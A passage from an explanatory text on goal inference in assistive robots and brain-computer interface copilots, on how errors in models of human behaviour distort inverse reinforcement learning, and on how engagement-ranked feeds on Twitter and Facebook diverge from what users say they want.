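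The copilot takes the action most similar to the user's command among those that are good enough, even if another action is better. Suppose the worst action is worth 0, the best is worth 10, and the tolerance is 0.6. Any action worth at least 4 is then acceptable. The copilot would carry out a command worth 5 but replace a command worth 2 with the most similar acceptable action.

Reddy and colleagues tested the copilot in *Lunar Lander*, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player could see the flags. The copilot raised the success rate of a simulated pilot with slow reactions from 15 to 28.7 percent and cut its crash rate from 75 to 18.6 percent. On its own, the copilot succeeded only 2.6 percent of the time because it had no information about where to land.

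All 12 people who played the game succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. In a smaller test, four people had to land a real drone with its camera pointing at an object the researchers had picked at random from four. The copilot could find the landing pad but had no information about which object to face, and people again did better with it than alone.

A list of goals still helped when an accurate one was available. For the slow pilot, a copilot that received a Bayesian estimate of the landing site outperformed one that received only the pilot's commands. The estimate was accurate because this pilot, apart from its delays, behaved much as the inference method assumed.

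The copilot also depended on the kind of user it had trained with. One simulated pilot only signaled the direction of the landing site and ignored gravity. When paired with this pilot, a copilot that had trained with it landed successfully 46 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for a copilot trained with the slow pilot and 10 percent for one trained with a pilot that sometimes pressed the wrong key. The copilot could therefore handle new landing sites without a list of them, but not an unfamiliar way of giving commands. A player who wanted to hover instead of land would probably also need a copilot trained on a different reward.

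### Unfamiliar places and unfamiliar goals

These studies show that habit prediction is weaker than goal inference in unfamiliar states. SARI's recordings include the state of the arm and the user's commands, but not the positions of objects. If someone moves the cup across the table, SARI's forecast will still lead to the cup's old position. A goal-inferring robot that can see the cup needs only to update its location and plan a new path. Small prediction errors can also build up in unfamiliar states.

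Goal inference is weaker when the goal is unfamiliar. A robot that has only the notepad and the tape on its list of goals can plan a path to either from anywhere, but that doesn't help someone who wants the drawer. This failure can also be harder to notice, because the probabilities of the listed goals add up to 1 even when none of them fits the person's actions well. The robot may therefore pull strongly toward one of them with little evidence that the person wants it.

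A predictor can also be confidently wrong, as SARI can be when a new goal is near an old one. Its advantage is that a check for unfamiliar situations can use the recordings directly, without a model of the user's goals. Such a check can also be too strict. Jonnavittula and colleagues tried an alternative check that measured how much the policy's suggestions varied. It kept returning control to the simulated user in a task it had seen five times, because the user's movements differed slightly from the recordings.

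### Using general knowledge to infer goals

Since 2025, several teams have used models trained on large amounts of text and images so that their systems depend less on a fixed list. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone steering a jar of pasta toward a laptop and a cooking pot. The jar may be closer to the laptop, but anyone who knows what pasta is for will expect the pasta to go into the pot.

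CASPER uses a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to propose actions that make sense in the scene. While the person steers, the model repeatedly chooses among these proposals. CASPER runs the model several times in parallel and suggests an action only if enough of the answers agree. If the person presses a key to accept, the robot carries out the action using a library of skills, such as pouring or opening a door.

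Thirteen people used CASPER and three alternatives for tasks with two to five steps. The averages were as follows.

| Method | Tasks completed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering without help | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Goal inferred from nearness to objects | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian inference from distance over time | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| CASPER | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

The two older forms of goal inference made people less successful than no help. In one offline test, they inferred that the user wanted to pour pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it. Both methods could select only a target object, so Liu and colleagues had CASPER select the skill for them. The Bayesian version in the user study also ignored the joystick commands, although including them made little difference to its average accuracy offline. These results show how much harm wrong guesses can do,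 but Liu and colleagues didn't test hindsight optimization or CASA.

The agreement check only partly protects against mistakes with unfamiliar goals. It reduced wrong predictions by making CASPER wait when the person's movements were ambiguous. But all the answers come from one model choosing from one set of proposals, so they can agree on a wrong goal if the right one isn't in the set. CASPER also can't perform a skill that isn't in its library.

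Fu and colleagues found these limits in CASPER when they compared it with their own system, which keeps revising its proposed goals. Both systems used the same language model and started with the same skills, but CASPER identified the goal less accurately. In a scene where neither system had relevant skills, CASPER kept trying to infer the goal but could not learn how to help.

That study also included SAPS, which blends the user's commands with a policy pretrained on robot demonstrations. Users told SAPS the goal aloud, so it didn't have to infer one. In the unfamiliar scene, they succeeded about 67 percent of the time with SAPS, compared with 100 percent by their third attempt with Fu's system. Giving SAPS the goal did not make up for its lack of demonstrations of the task. CASPER and CASA both did well in their own designers' studies and badly in a competitor's, so any one ranking warrants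 caution.

*Assistron* (2026) combines a similar pretrained policy with Bayesian inference. Users had to rearrange objects to match a picture that the robot couldn't see, using a joystick and voice commands. They were active 56.5 percent of the time, and the robot worked by itself for the rest. *GUIDER* (2026) estimates which grasps the user may intend and leaves the choice of help to a separate program, so an engineer can make the robot more cautious without changing how it infers goals.

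### Letting the user see the guess

A wrong guess does less harm if the user notices it early. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) reports a study in which 25 people used a robot arm that displayed its inferred goal or announced it aloud. The control method stayed the same, but this feedback made the robot's guesses and the users' intentions match more closely and reduced the need for corrections.

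*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) points out that even when a robot guesses the user's goal correctly, users who can't tell that it has understood them keep steering when they could stop. Its solution is to make the arm move in a way that clearly singles out one object, so that users can see what the robot has guessed.

### Copilots for brain–computer interfaces

Goal inference matters even more when the user's commands are weak. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system that lets the user move a computer cursor or a robot arm. The system reads brain signals through the scalp, and an AI copilot helps infer what the user is trying to do.

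With the copilot, a participant with paralysis hit targets with the cursor at 3.9 times the previous rate, according to the study's abstract as quoted in Special Education Today. The participant also used the arm to move blocks to random locations, which had been impossible without the copilot. The improvement is large, but it comes from one person with paralysis and from tasks with clearly defined targets. In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), one of the researchers says they expect more general models to widen the range of intentions the copilot can infer.

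New goals are likely to be especially hard to detect when the user's commands come from noisy brain signals. CASA treats a poor fit between the commands and every known goal as a sign that the user wants something else, but noise may cause a poor fit even when the user wants one of the known goals. A copilot that returned control whenever the fit was poor would withdraw its help when the user most needed it, while one that ignored the poor fit could steer her toward a target she didn't want.

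## When the user makes mistakes

Noise in a brain signal pushes a cursor in every direction, so a system can average much of it out. Many human errors don't average out, because the same causes keep producing them. The table shows what a cloned policy and a goal-inferring system that assumes noisy rationality would each learn from four kinds of error made by the man with the walking frame.

| Error | Example | Cloned policy | Goal inference with noisy rationality |
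|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | He wants tea but once turns toward the garden | Gives the wrong turn a small probability | Briefly favors the garden, then recovers |
| Systematic bias | He wants to do his exercises but puts them off every day | Forecasts another delay | Infers that he cares little about the exercises |
| False belief | He goes to the kitchen for milk, not knowing it has run out | Forecasts the trip | Infers that he wants something else there |
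| Failed plan | He walks to the locked garden door without the key | Forecasts the same trip if he has made it before | Lowers the probability that he wants the garden |

Both approaches handle slips well. If the user takes three turns toward the kitchen and one away from it, and β is 2, goal inference still gives a probability of 0.98 that he wants tea. A cloned policy that always takes its most probable action leaves out his rare wrong turns, so in familiar situations it can make fewer slips than he does. The other three kinds of error cause more trouble.

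### Repeated errors in the training data

Kleinberg and colleagues describe programs that read x-rays. Developers rarely know what was physically wrong with each patient, so they usually train the program on radiologists' diagnoses. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgment. Developers then test the program by comparing its answers on new x-rays with radiologists' diagnoses. On this test, a program that repeats the radiologists' errors scores better than one that avoids them.

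Radiologists may make up to 25 percent more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. They may also ignore how common each condition is, or commit the gambler's fallacy by expecting a positive x-ray after a run of negative ones. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a program trained to predict radiologists' diagnoses will automate all these biases along with their expertise.

Some of these biases should carry over to the program more than others. A program that sees one x-ray at a time, with no record of the hour or the previous patients, can't detect when a doctor was tired or thought a positive result was due. If the resulting errors go in both directions, they partly cancel out over many diagnoses. But a doctor who ignores how rare a disease is will misread similar x-rays in the same way each time, and more data will make the program copy that error more exactly. Fatigue has the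 same effect if it mostly makes doctors miss things. A developer who recorded the hours worked could have the program predict what a rested doctor would say, but Kleinberg and colleagues report that developers typically don't collect this information.

Their baseball example, a hypothetical robot umpire that learns to call balls and strikes by watching human umpires, shows an error that more data can't remove. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, so the robot would learn the oval.

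Programs that detect knee pain are a real example. Developers usually train them to predict a clinician's judgment of the knee instead of the patient's pain, and clinicians are more likely to overlook physical problems in the knees of Black and low-income patients. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they have less direct evidence of harm from automated expertise than from social media.

In both examples, the developer could keep the predictor and change what it predicts. A robot umpire could learn from the strike zone in the rulebook, and a knee program could learn from patients' reports of pain. This requires a record of the right answer, and an assistant seldom has a record of what its user wants.

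### Reversed controls

Goal inference can do worse than copying the user's error. Suppose a woman is steering a robot arm toward a cup on the left, with a glass on the right. She mistakenly thinks the controls are reversed, so she pushes the joystick right to move the arm left. The robot assumes she knows how the joystick works. It models her choices as noisily rational, with β = 2 and a value gap of 1 between moving toward an object and moving away from it.

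Under these assumptions, someone who wants the cup pushes right with probability 0.12, and someone who wants the glass does so with probability 0.88. The robot's belief in the true goal falls from 0.5 to 0.12 after her first push and to 0.02 after her second. The robot would have done better to ignore her pushes and stay at 0.5. She may soon notice that the arm is going the wrong way, but a robot that sets its share of control by its confidence could already be pulling toward the glass.

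A lower β only delays the error, because the belief keeps falling as she keeps pushing.

A predictor might avoid this mistake if it had recordings of her earlier attempts. If she often began by pushing right and eventually reached an object on the left, the predictor could learn that connection without any information about its cause. But a predictor that cloned only her joystick commands would push right too.

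The robot could instead allow for the possibility that she has the controls reversed. If it assigns this a probability of 0.1, its confidence that she wants the cup falls to 0.20 after one push and 0.11 after two, but never below 0.10. That confidence also never recovers, because a confused user who wants the cup behaves exactly like a well-informed user who wants the glass.

A task with a known goal can separate the two. Suppose the robot first watches her reach for an object it knows she wants. If she pushes the wrong way twice, the probability that she has the controls reversed rises from 0.10 to 0.86. When she then pushes right in a new task, the robot's belief that she wants the object on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.77.

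### Learning what the user believes

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method. They assume that a user acts sensibly given her beliefs about the device, even if those beliefs are wrong. Their program takes her actions on tasks with known goals and searches for the laws of motion that would have made those actions sensible.

The system needs several such tasks because, with only one, it could explain everything she does by assuming she expects every button to take her straight to the target. That belief would explain little of her behavior once the target moved.

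After learning her beliefs, the program can help with a new task without knowing the goal. When she gives a command u in situation s, it works out where she expects the command to take her, then chooses the action that will really take her there:

a* = argminₐ D(T_user(s′ | s, u) ‖ T_real(s′ | s, a)).

T_user gives the probabilities of the next situation s′ according to the user's beliefs, T_real gives the true probabilities, and D measures the difference between them. If she pushes right because she expects the arm to go left, the program moves it left.

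Reddy and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who were wrong about what the four direction buttons did. On a grid of 49 squares, one user had the same misunderstanding on every square, while another's varied from square to square. The program learned the consistent misunderstanding much more easily, and it became more accurate with more training tasks.

They also tried to infer the reward function of a user whose buttons were consistently scrambled. Standard inverse reinforcement learning failed because it assumed that the user knew what the buttons did. It succeeded when it used the user's beliefs, which the program had learned separately. Learning the beliefs and the reward at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

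In the human study, 12 people played *Lunar Lander*, with nine possible landing sites, for 45 rounds with help and 45 without. Without help, they played as though they underestimated gravity, and they often crashed. The program found that their actions would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, so it moved the real lander the way those actions would have moved it in that version.

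With this help, players had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. The lander's average speed fell by 30 percent, and players went from 18 to 84 actions per minute, which let them steady the craft. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their "intended actions" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Their agreement that it carried out their "actions" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, a difference that could have been due to chance. We would expect this pattern if the program was changing players' commands to match what they meant.

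The study is weaker evidence that the players held the beliefs the program attributed to them. A slower lander is probably easier for anyone to fly, including someone who understands gravity but reacts slowly. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the true physics and plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort. The help was also not personalized, since the program used data from earlier players, though the researchers later checked that each player's own data led to the same model.

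The method assumes that the user's beliefs stay fixed. If the woman with the joystick discovers her mistake, a program that keeps reversing her commands will itself cause errors.

### Plans that fail

People also fail when they understand their surroundings but don't think far enough ahead. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, models a person who plans a few steps, carries them out and then plans again. Their program can infer a goal even from actions that lead to failure.

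Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended this model to cover three kinds of mistake:

- **Goals:** the person may temporarily confuse the goal with a similar one, such as a misspelled version of a word.
- **Plans:** the person searches for a route with a limited budget, drawn at random each time, and may overlook an obstacle beyond the end of the search.
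- **Actions:** the person occasionally does something other than the next step of the plan.

The rest works as in ordinary inverse planning.

The team compared the program with human observers in two experiments. In the first, 18 people watched a character in a maze try to collect one of three gems. Some gems were behind locked doors, and each key worked only once. In one animation, the character headed for a red gem, unlocked the first door without collecting the two other keys it would need, and got stuck at the second door.

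As soon as the first door opened, observers recognized that the character wanted the red gem, though they could see that the character would never reach it. The program's inferences matched theirs. The standard noisily rational model treats a goal that has become impossible as one the person probably never had, so it shifted instead toward a yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without a key.

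In the second experiment, 27 people watched a character stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In one animation, the character spelled "cwoer" before correcting it to "cower". Observers identified the word as soon as all its letters were in the stack. The standard model gave "cower" and "power" equal probability until the last step.

Across all the animations, the full model's goal probabilities correlated with the observers' at 0.88 in the maze and 0.89 with the blocks. Simpler models fit slightly better in some categories. In the maze, models that allowed only for mistaken actions did best on mistaken actions. With the blocks, some simpler models did slightly better on mistaken plans and mistaken actions, perhaps because the planning mistakes there took only one or two moves to undo and so looked like slips.

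The researchers tuned every model separately to each animation, which raises all the correlations and probably favors models with more settings to adjust. They also measured agreement with human observers and did not test whether an assistant could use the inferences to help. In the maze, the decisive clue came when the character used its key, which was too late to prevent the mistake. To help, an assistant would have had to suspect one step earlier that the character wanted the red gem, or find another key.

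Language-model assistants face similar errors in written requests. *Mis-prompt* (2025) is a benchmark of prompts containing errors. It grades whether a response tries to identify an error, whether it finds the right one, whether it tries to correct the error, whether the correction is right, and whether it gives the user meaningful guidance for improving the request. Separate grades are useful because a model may detect an error and still correct it in a way the user didn't intend. The benchmark covers mistakes in the wording of a prompt, which are easier to isolate than the mistakes a person makes partway through a task.

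### Why the model of error matters so much

Programs like these depend on someone describing the right kinds of mistake. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that this is the central difficulty of inferring what people want. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", a program has unlimited computing power, knows what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He regards even this problem as wide open.

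His argument concerns assistants that should do better than the people they learn from. With a perfectly accurate model of a person's behavior, a program can imitate that person, mistakes included. To improve on the person, it must discard parts of the behavior, and it can determine which parts only with a model of the mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought", he writes. Maximizing predictive accuracy won't produce such a model, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem later confirmed.

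Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also thinks that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals may be as hard as describing human behavior completely.

Steinhardt and Evans show how plausible but incomplete models go wrong. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a program that assumes she knew the opening hours may infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, it may infer that he likes resetting them.

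In the main example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and waits until the last day. A fully rational person would write it on the first day or never, since waiting only lowers the reward. After six days of delay, a program that models her as rational apart from random errors therefore assigns a very high probability to her not caring enough about the paper to write it. When she finally writes it, the program attributes the whole sequence to random error, and its estimate of how much the paper matters to her returns almost to where it began.

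People may delay work they care about because they give extra weight to the immediate future. Suppose writing the paper takes Alice 1 unit of effort and brings a reward of 5 two days later, and that she divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d, which is a form of hyperbolic discounting. Writing today is worth −1 + 5/3, or 0.67. Writing tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 5/4, or 0.75, so she waits. She makes the same comparison every day until the deadline, when she can't wait any longer and writes the paper because 0.67 is better than nothing. When Steinhardt and Evans had their program include this discounting as a possible explanation of Alice's behavior, it never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

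Predictive accuracy is an especially poor guide to people's goals when they follow long-term plans. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks predicts her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. One that models her plan should reach 100 percent, but a few small errors about the details would make it less accurate than the first.

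### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly wrong inferred goals or completely wrong ones. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that either can happen.

Hong and colleagues' negative result concerns continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any recording and any assumed model of the person, they construct a hypothetical person who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward function is far from the one a program would infer. This person has an abnormally strong attraction to the exact actions in the recording and almost none to nearly identical actions. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

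Their positive result excludes these sudden jumps. Let θ be the numbers that describe the true reward function and θ̂ the program's estimate of them. The average squared error then satisfies

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) D,

where D measures how far the assumed probabilities of the person's actions are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c is larger when behavior changes more sharply with the reward. If c is 4 and D is 0.02, the average error is at most 0.01, and halving D halves this limit.

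The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates this plausible-sounding condition.

They also collected *Lunar Lander* attempts from 10 people, who, like the players in the study by Reddy and colleagues, failed to allow properly for gravity. The researchers cloned a policy from these attempts to represent the true human. As they changed the assumed model step by step from a near-perfect player to the cloned policy, the error in the inferred landing site shrank. However, the program had to infer only one number, and the proofs assume that behavior identifies a single best reward function.

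*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) dropped that last assumption and found that the kind of error matters. If a model assumes noisy rationality but has the wrong value of β, the inferred reward function still ranks all policies correctly. If the person's slips follow a different pattern, the inferred reward function still has the right optimal policies, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A summary of the paper gives the example of someone who usually takes the best action and otherwise picks at random. Assuming perfect rationality provides no such protection.

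But none of the standard models is robust to any mistake about how the person discounts the future or how actions affect the world. The woman with the joystick is an example of the second kind, since she plans with the wrong idea of what her actions do. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the possible error in the inferred reward function on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all policies identically. They could not guarantee an error below 0.5, which they describe as very large, however small either mistake was.

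These are worst cases, and the error can be much smaller in a simple example. Suppose a man is equally likely to choose a biscuit one minute away or tea four minutes away, and rewards lose a tenth of their value with each minute of delay. Tea must then be worth 1/0.9³, or 1.37 biscuits, to him. An observer who thinks that rewards halve every minute will conclude that tea is worth 8 biscuits. One who thinks that rewards keep 0.89 of their value each minute, instead of 0.9, will get 1.42, which is nearly right. But by the theorem, even the second observer would be badly wrong for some other reward functions, like the corridor rewards that cancel at only one discount rate. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such functions in advance might help, provided that the true one isn't ruled out too.

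They also criticize how Hong and colleagues measure error, because a slight liking for tea and an equally slight dislike of it are close together as numbers but rank the options in opposite orders. Their own measure, however, ignores the size of the stakes, so it counts this reversal as the largest possible error even if the man hardly cares which drink he gets. Neither directly measures how much harm an assistant would do by acting on the estimate.

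### When mistakes reveal more

Mistakes can also help an assistant that understands them. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that some irrational behavior reveals more about a person's goals than perfectly rational behavior does.

If two men both prefer tea to the garden, one slightly and one strongly, and both are perfectly rational, they turn left for tea every time and an observer can't tell them apart. If they are noisily rational with β = 2, a man with a value gap of 0.5 turns left 73 percent of the time, and a man with a gap of 2 does so 98 percent of the time. An observer can therefore use how often each man errs to infer how strong his preference is. Chan and colleagues proved that in some problems of this kind, an observer can infer the reward function completely from noisy choices but learn nothing about it from rational ones.

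The same effect appeared in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged similarly under all of them, so the program could infer almost nothing about her reward function from watching her. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only when she cared enough about speed. Watching the driver who planned three steps ahead was about as informative as narrowing the four possibilities down to two.

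One study simulated eight types of irrationality in small random environments, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. With enough data, seven of the eight types, at some level of severity, allowed better inference than rational behavior did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

These benefits depend on the program using the correct model. When it assumed noisy rationality for people with other biases, the results could be worse than making no inference at all, as with the reversed controls. An approximate model often avoided the worst results. In many cases, the program did better than it did assuming noisy rationality when it had the type of bias but not its strength, or when it treated one form of short-sightedness as another.

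The people in these experiments were all simulated, and each had one known bias. Real people have several biases at once, and Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can't check the inferences against a real person's reward function, because nobody can observe it directly.

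## What recommender systems learn from clicks

A recommender system chooses which films, posts or products to show each user. Its designers can't observe what people value, so they usually measure engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and use it to decide what to show next. This works only to the extent that people engage with the things they value.

### How a feed ranks posts

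A social media platform has far more posts than any user will read, so it ranks them. A program trained on past behavior predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post, and the platform puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that Twitter, now X, was using in April 2023. The system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

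A platform that predicts several kinds of engagement has to combine them into one score. Suppose it counts a like as 1 point and a reply as 10. A user has a 20 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, which gives the photo 0.3 points. She has a 5 percent chance of liking a stranger's political rant and a 4 percent chance of replying, which gives the rant 0.45. The platform ranks the rant first, although she is four times as likely to like the photo. The program predicts whether she will reply but doesn't represent why, so an angry reply counts as much as a grateful one.

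A recommender that predicts which posts a user will click is predicting habits, with the post as part of the situation. Designers sometimes correct for how clicks arise. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of search engines, where people click on results near the top partly because they stop reading early. If 80 percent of users look at the first result and 8 percent click on it, one in ten of those who saw it clicked. If only 20 percent look at the fifth result and 4 percent click on it, one in five of those who saw it clicked, so the fifth result may be better. Eye-tracking studies measured this effect, and engineers used the measurements to improve rankings without modeling anything else about what searchers want.

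### A platform that means well

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* sets aside the common explanation that feeds are unsatisfying because platforms profit from wasted time, and models a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy. The platform still fails because it assumes that people spend time on what they enjoy. Economists call this the assumption of revealed preference, and it is the same mistake the smart pantry made about its owner's chips.

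The model divides each user into an impulsive part, called system 1, and a reflective part, called system 2. The user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to system 1, she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides. System 2 also decides whether to visit the platform at all, and it takes into account that system 1 may keep her there too long. Four numbers describe the situation:

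- **v** is the average value of an item to system 2 while she still wants more.
- **W** is the value of what she could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- **p** is the probability that an item appeals to system 1. The paper calls this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, system 2 wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough, but system 1 keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Those items give system 2 nothing and cost W each. The expected session length is therefore

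1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

and the expected benefit to the user is

max[(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p), 0].

The benefit can't fall below zero because she can stay away.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 1/2. With p = 0, she looks at two items on average and gains 1 from each. Raising p to 1/2 adds one unwanted item to the average session, and raising it to 2/3 adds two. The platform could instead lengthen her sessions by finding content that holds system 2's interest for longer, which means raising q and leaving p at 0. The table compares these two changes.

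| Average session | Benefit if q rises | Benefit if p rises |
|---|---|---|
| 2 items | 2 (q = 1/2) | 2 (p = 0) |
| 3 items | 3 (q = 2/3) | 1 (p = 1/2) |
| 4 items | 4 (q = 3/4) | 0 (p = 2/3) |

A platform that records only average session length gets the values 2, 3 and 4 in both cases, so its operators would conclude each time that users were getting happier.

If p rises above 2/3, the user loses more from a visit than she gains, so she stops visiting and her session length drops from 4 to 0. The platform would see engagement climb steadily until she quit without warning. The paper proves that whenever p alone varies, sessions get longer as p rises until she stops visiting. Her sessions are therefore longest at the highest p for which she still visits, where her net benefit is zero.

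Removing everything that appeals to system 1 would not solve the problem either, because impulsive appeal and real value often go together. Suppose v = 2 + 2p, so that more moreish items are also more valuable. The user's benefit then rises from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 1/2, before falling to 0 at about p = 0.84. At those same values of p, the average session lasts 2, 3 and about 7.4 items. Sessions keep getting longer after the benefit starts to fall, so session length alone doesn't show when more engagement has stopped helping the user.

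Someone with no stake in the platform would make the same mistake. The paper describes a hypothetical browser plug-in that reorders a feed on the user's behalf. If the plug-in can observe only her activity, it too will favor whatever keeps her scrolling. A restaurant has better information, since it at least knows the nutritional content of its food.

The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that p, q and v stay the same throughout a session and that the user can estimate what a visit will be worth to her, and it leaves out cravings that build up with use. A variant in which her enjoyment fades steadily, instead of ending at a random moment, gives similar behavior. The model shows how a well-meaning platform could harm its users, but not how often this happens. The paper cites experiments in which people induced to stop using social media appeared no less happy, and some appeared happier.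 These results fit the model, but they would also fit a platform that was exploiting its users on purpose.

### Hasty and careful choices on Facebook

A platform can compare different kinds of behavior to find out how much engagement is impulsive. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that clicking on an article is probably more automatic than reading it to the end or commenting on it. When clicks suggest different preferences than those other behaviors do, the platform has reason to trust clicks less.

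Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, used a comparison of this kind to study bias toward people's own social group. Psychologists have found that such bias is stronger in quick decisions than in slow ones. The researchers therefore expected a program trained on quick decisions to be more biased, even if its users had no wish to favor their own group. They give the probability of a click as

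P(click) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u(1 − bg))),

where u is how much the user wants to see the post and g is 1 if someone from another group wrote it and 0 otherwise. The number b measures the bias, and it is larger when people choose in haste.

A user who wants two posts equally, with u = 1 for both, clicks on the one from her own group 73 percent of the time. She clicks on the other post 71 percent of the time if b is 0.1 when she chooses carefully, and 67 percent if b is 0.3 when she hurries. Even the smaller gap can matter a great deal in a ranking. Chance might lead her to click on either post on a given day, but a program that ranks posts by their predicted average click rates will put the one from her own group first every time, unless something else about the posts outweighs the difference.

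Agan and colleagues first tested the idea in a laboratory. Subjects chose among films recommended by strangers whose names suggested which group they belonged to. Subjects favored recommendations from their own group, especially when the researchers made them hurry. A recommender trained on the hurried choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the recommender's bias was easier to detect than the bias in the choices it had learned from.

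The researchers then audited two ranking systems on Facebook. News Feed ranked posts from a user's friends, and People You May Know ranked potential new friends. Users reported acting more automatically when they scrolled through posts than when they considered whom to befriend. For each post or suggested friend, the researchers recorded its rank and asked the user how much she wanted to see it.

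In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even when the user wanted to see both equally. The difference was large enough that posts from the user's own group in the bottom quarter of her preferences ranked nearly as high, on average, as posts from the other group in the second quarter. In India, News Feed did the same to posts by Muslim friends of Hindu users and by Hindu friends of Muslim users. The team detected no bias in People You May Know in either country.

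The laboratory experiment is the better evidence that haste causes the bias, because the researchers randomly assigned people to hurry. The two Facebook systems differ in many ways besides how automatically people use them, and nobody outside the company knew exactly how either worked. Users might also have hidden their prejudice when answering questions about posts. Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about discrimination and would have had the same motive to hide prejudice when rating suggested friends.

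A biased ranking can also add to people's own bias. Because people read from the top, they choose more items from their own group than they would if the order were random. The researchers found preliminary evidence of this combined effect in both the laboratory and News Feed.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues asked more generally whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people who used Twitter at least a few times a week. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted Twitter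 to show them tweets like each one.

The chronological list was needed for comparison because people choose whom to follow. If the ranked list were angry only because users liked angry accounts, the chronological list would have been equally angry. The table shows the difference between the two lists in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings varied among the chronological tweets.

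| Rating | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

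Twitter's ranking thus showed people angrier and more partisan tweets than their choice of accounts could explain. It was slightly better than chronological order at showing people tweets they wanted, but worse for political tweets. Chronological order is an easy standard to beat, since it uses no information about people's tastes beyond which accounts they follow. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking increased time spent on the platform. Judging the ranking by time alone would have missed users' dissatisfaction with the political tweets.

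The researchers expected the ranked tweets to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they assumed a platform would want people to leave in a good mood. Readers did report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

The team then built a third list for each person. They took the roughly twenty tweets the person had rated, scored each 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the ten with the highest scores. They had not planned this analysis in advance. Compared with Twitter's ranking, the new list contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

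Partisanship fell almost entirely because the list contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell because the list contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People still preferred to hear from their allies when they chose on reflection.

The opposite happened on Facebook, where people's stated wishes were less biased than the ranking. The two studies looked at different groups. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favor their own political side as a considered preference, but favor their own race or religion more often as a reflex they don't endorse.

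A variation on the third list did better. Many tweets had the same score, and the researchers had ordered these at random. When they instead put tweets without hostility to the other side first, hostile content fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side. This small rule therefore removed much of the conflict between what is good for public debate and what people said they wanted.

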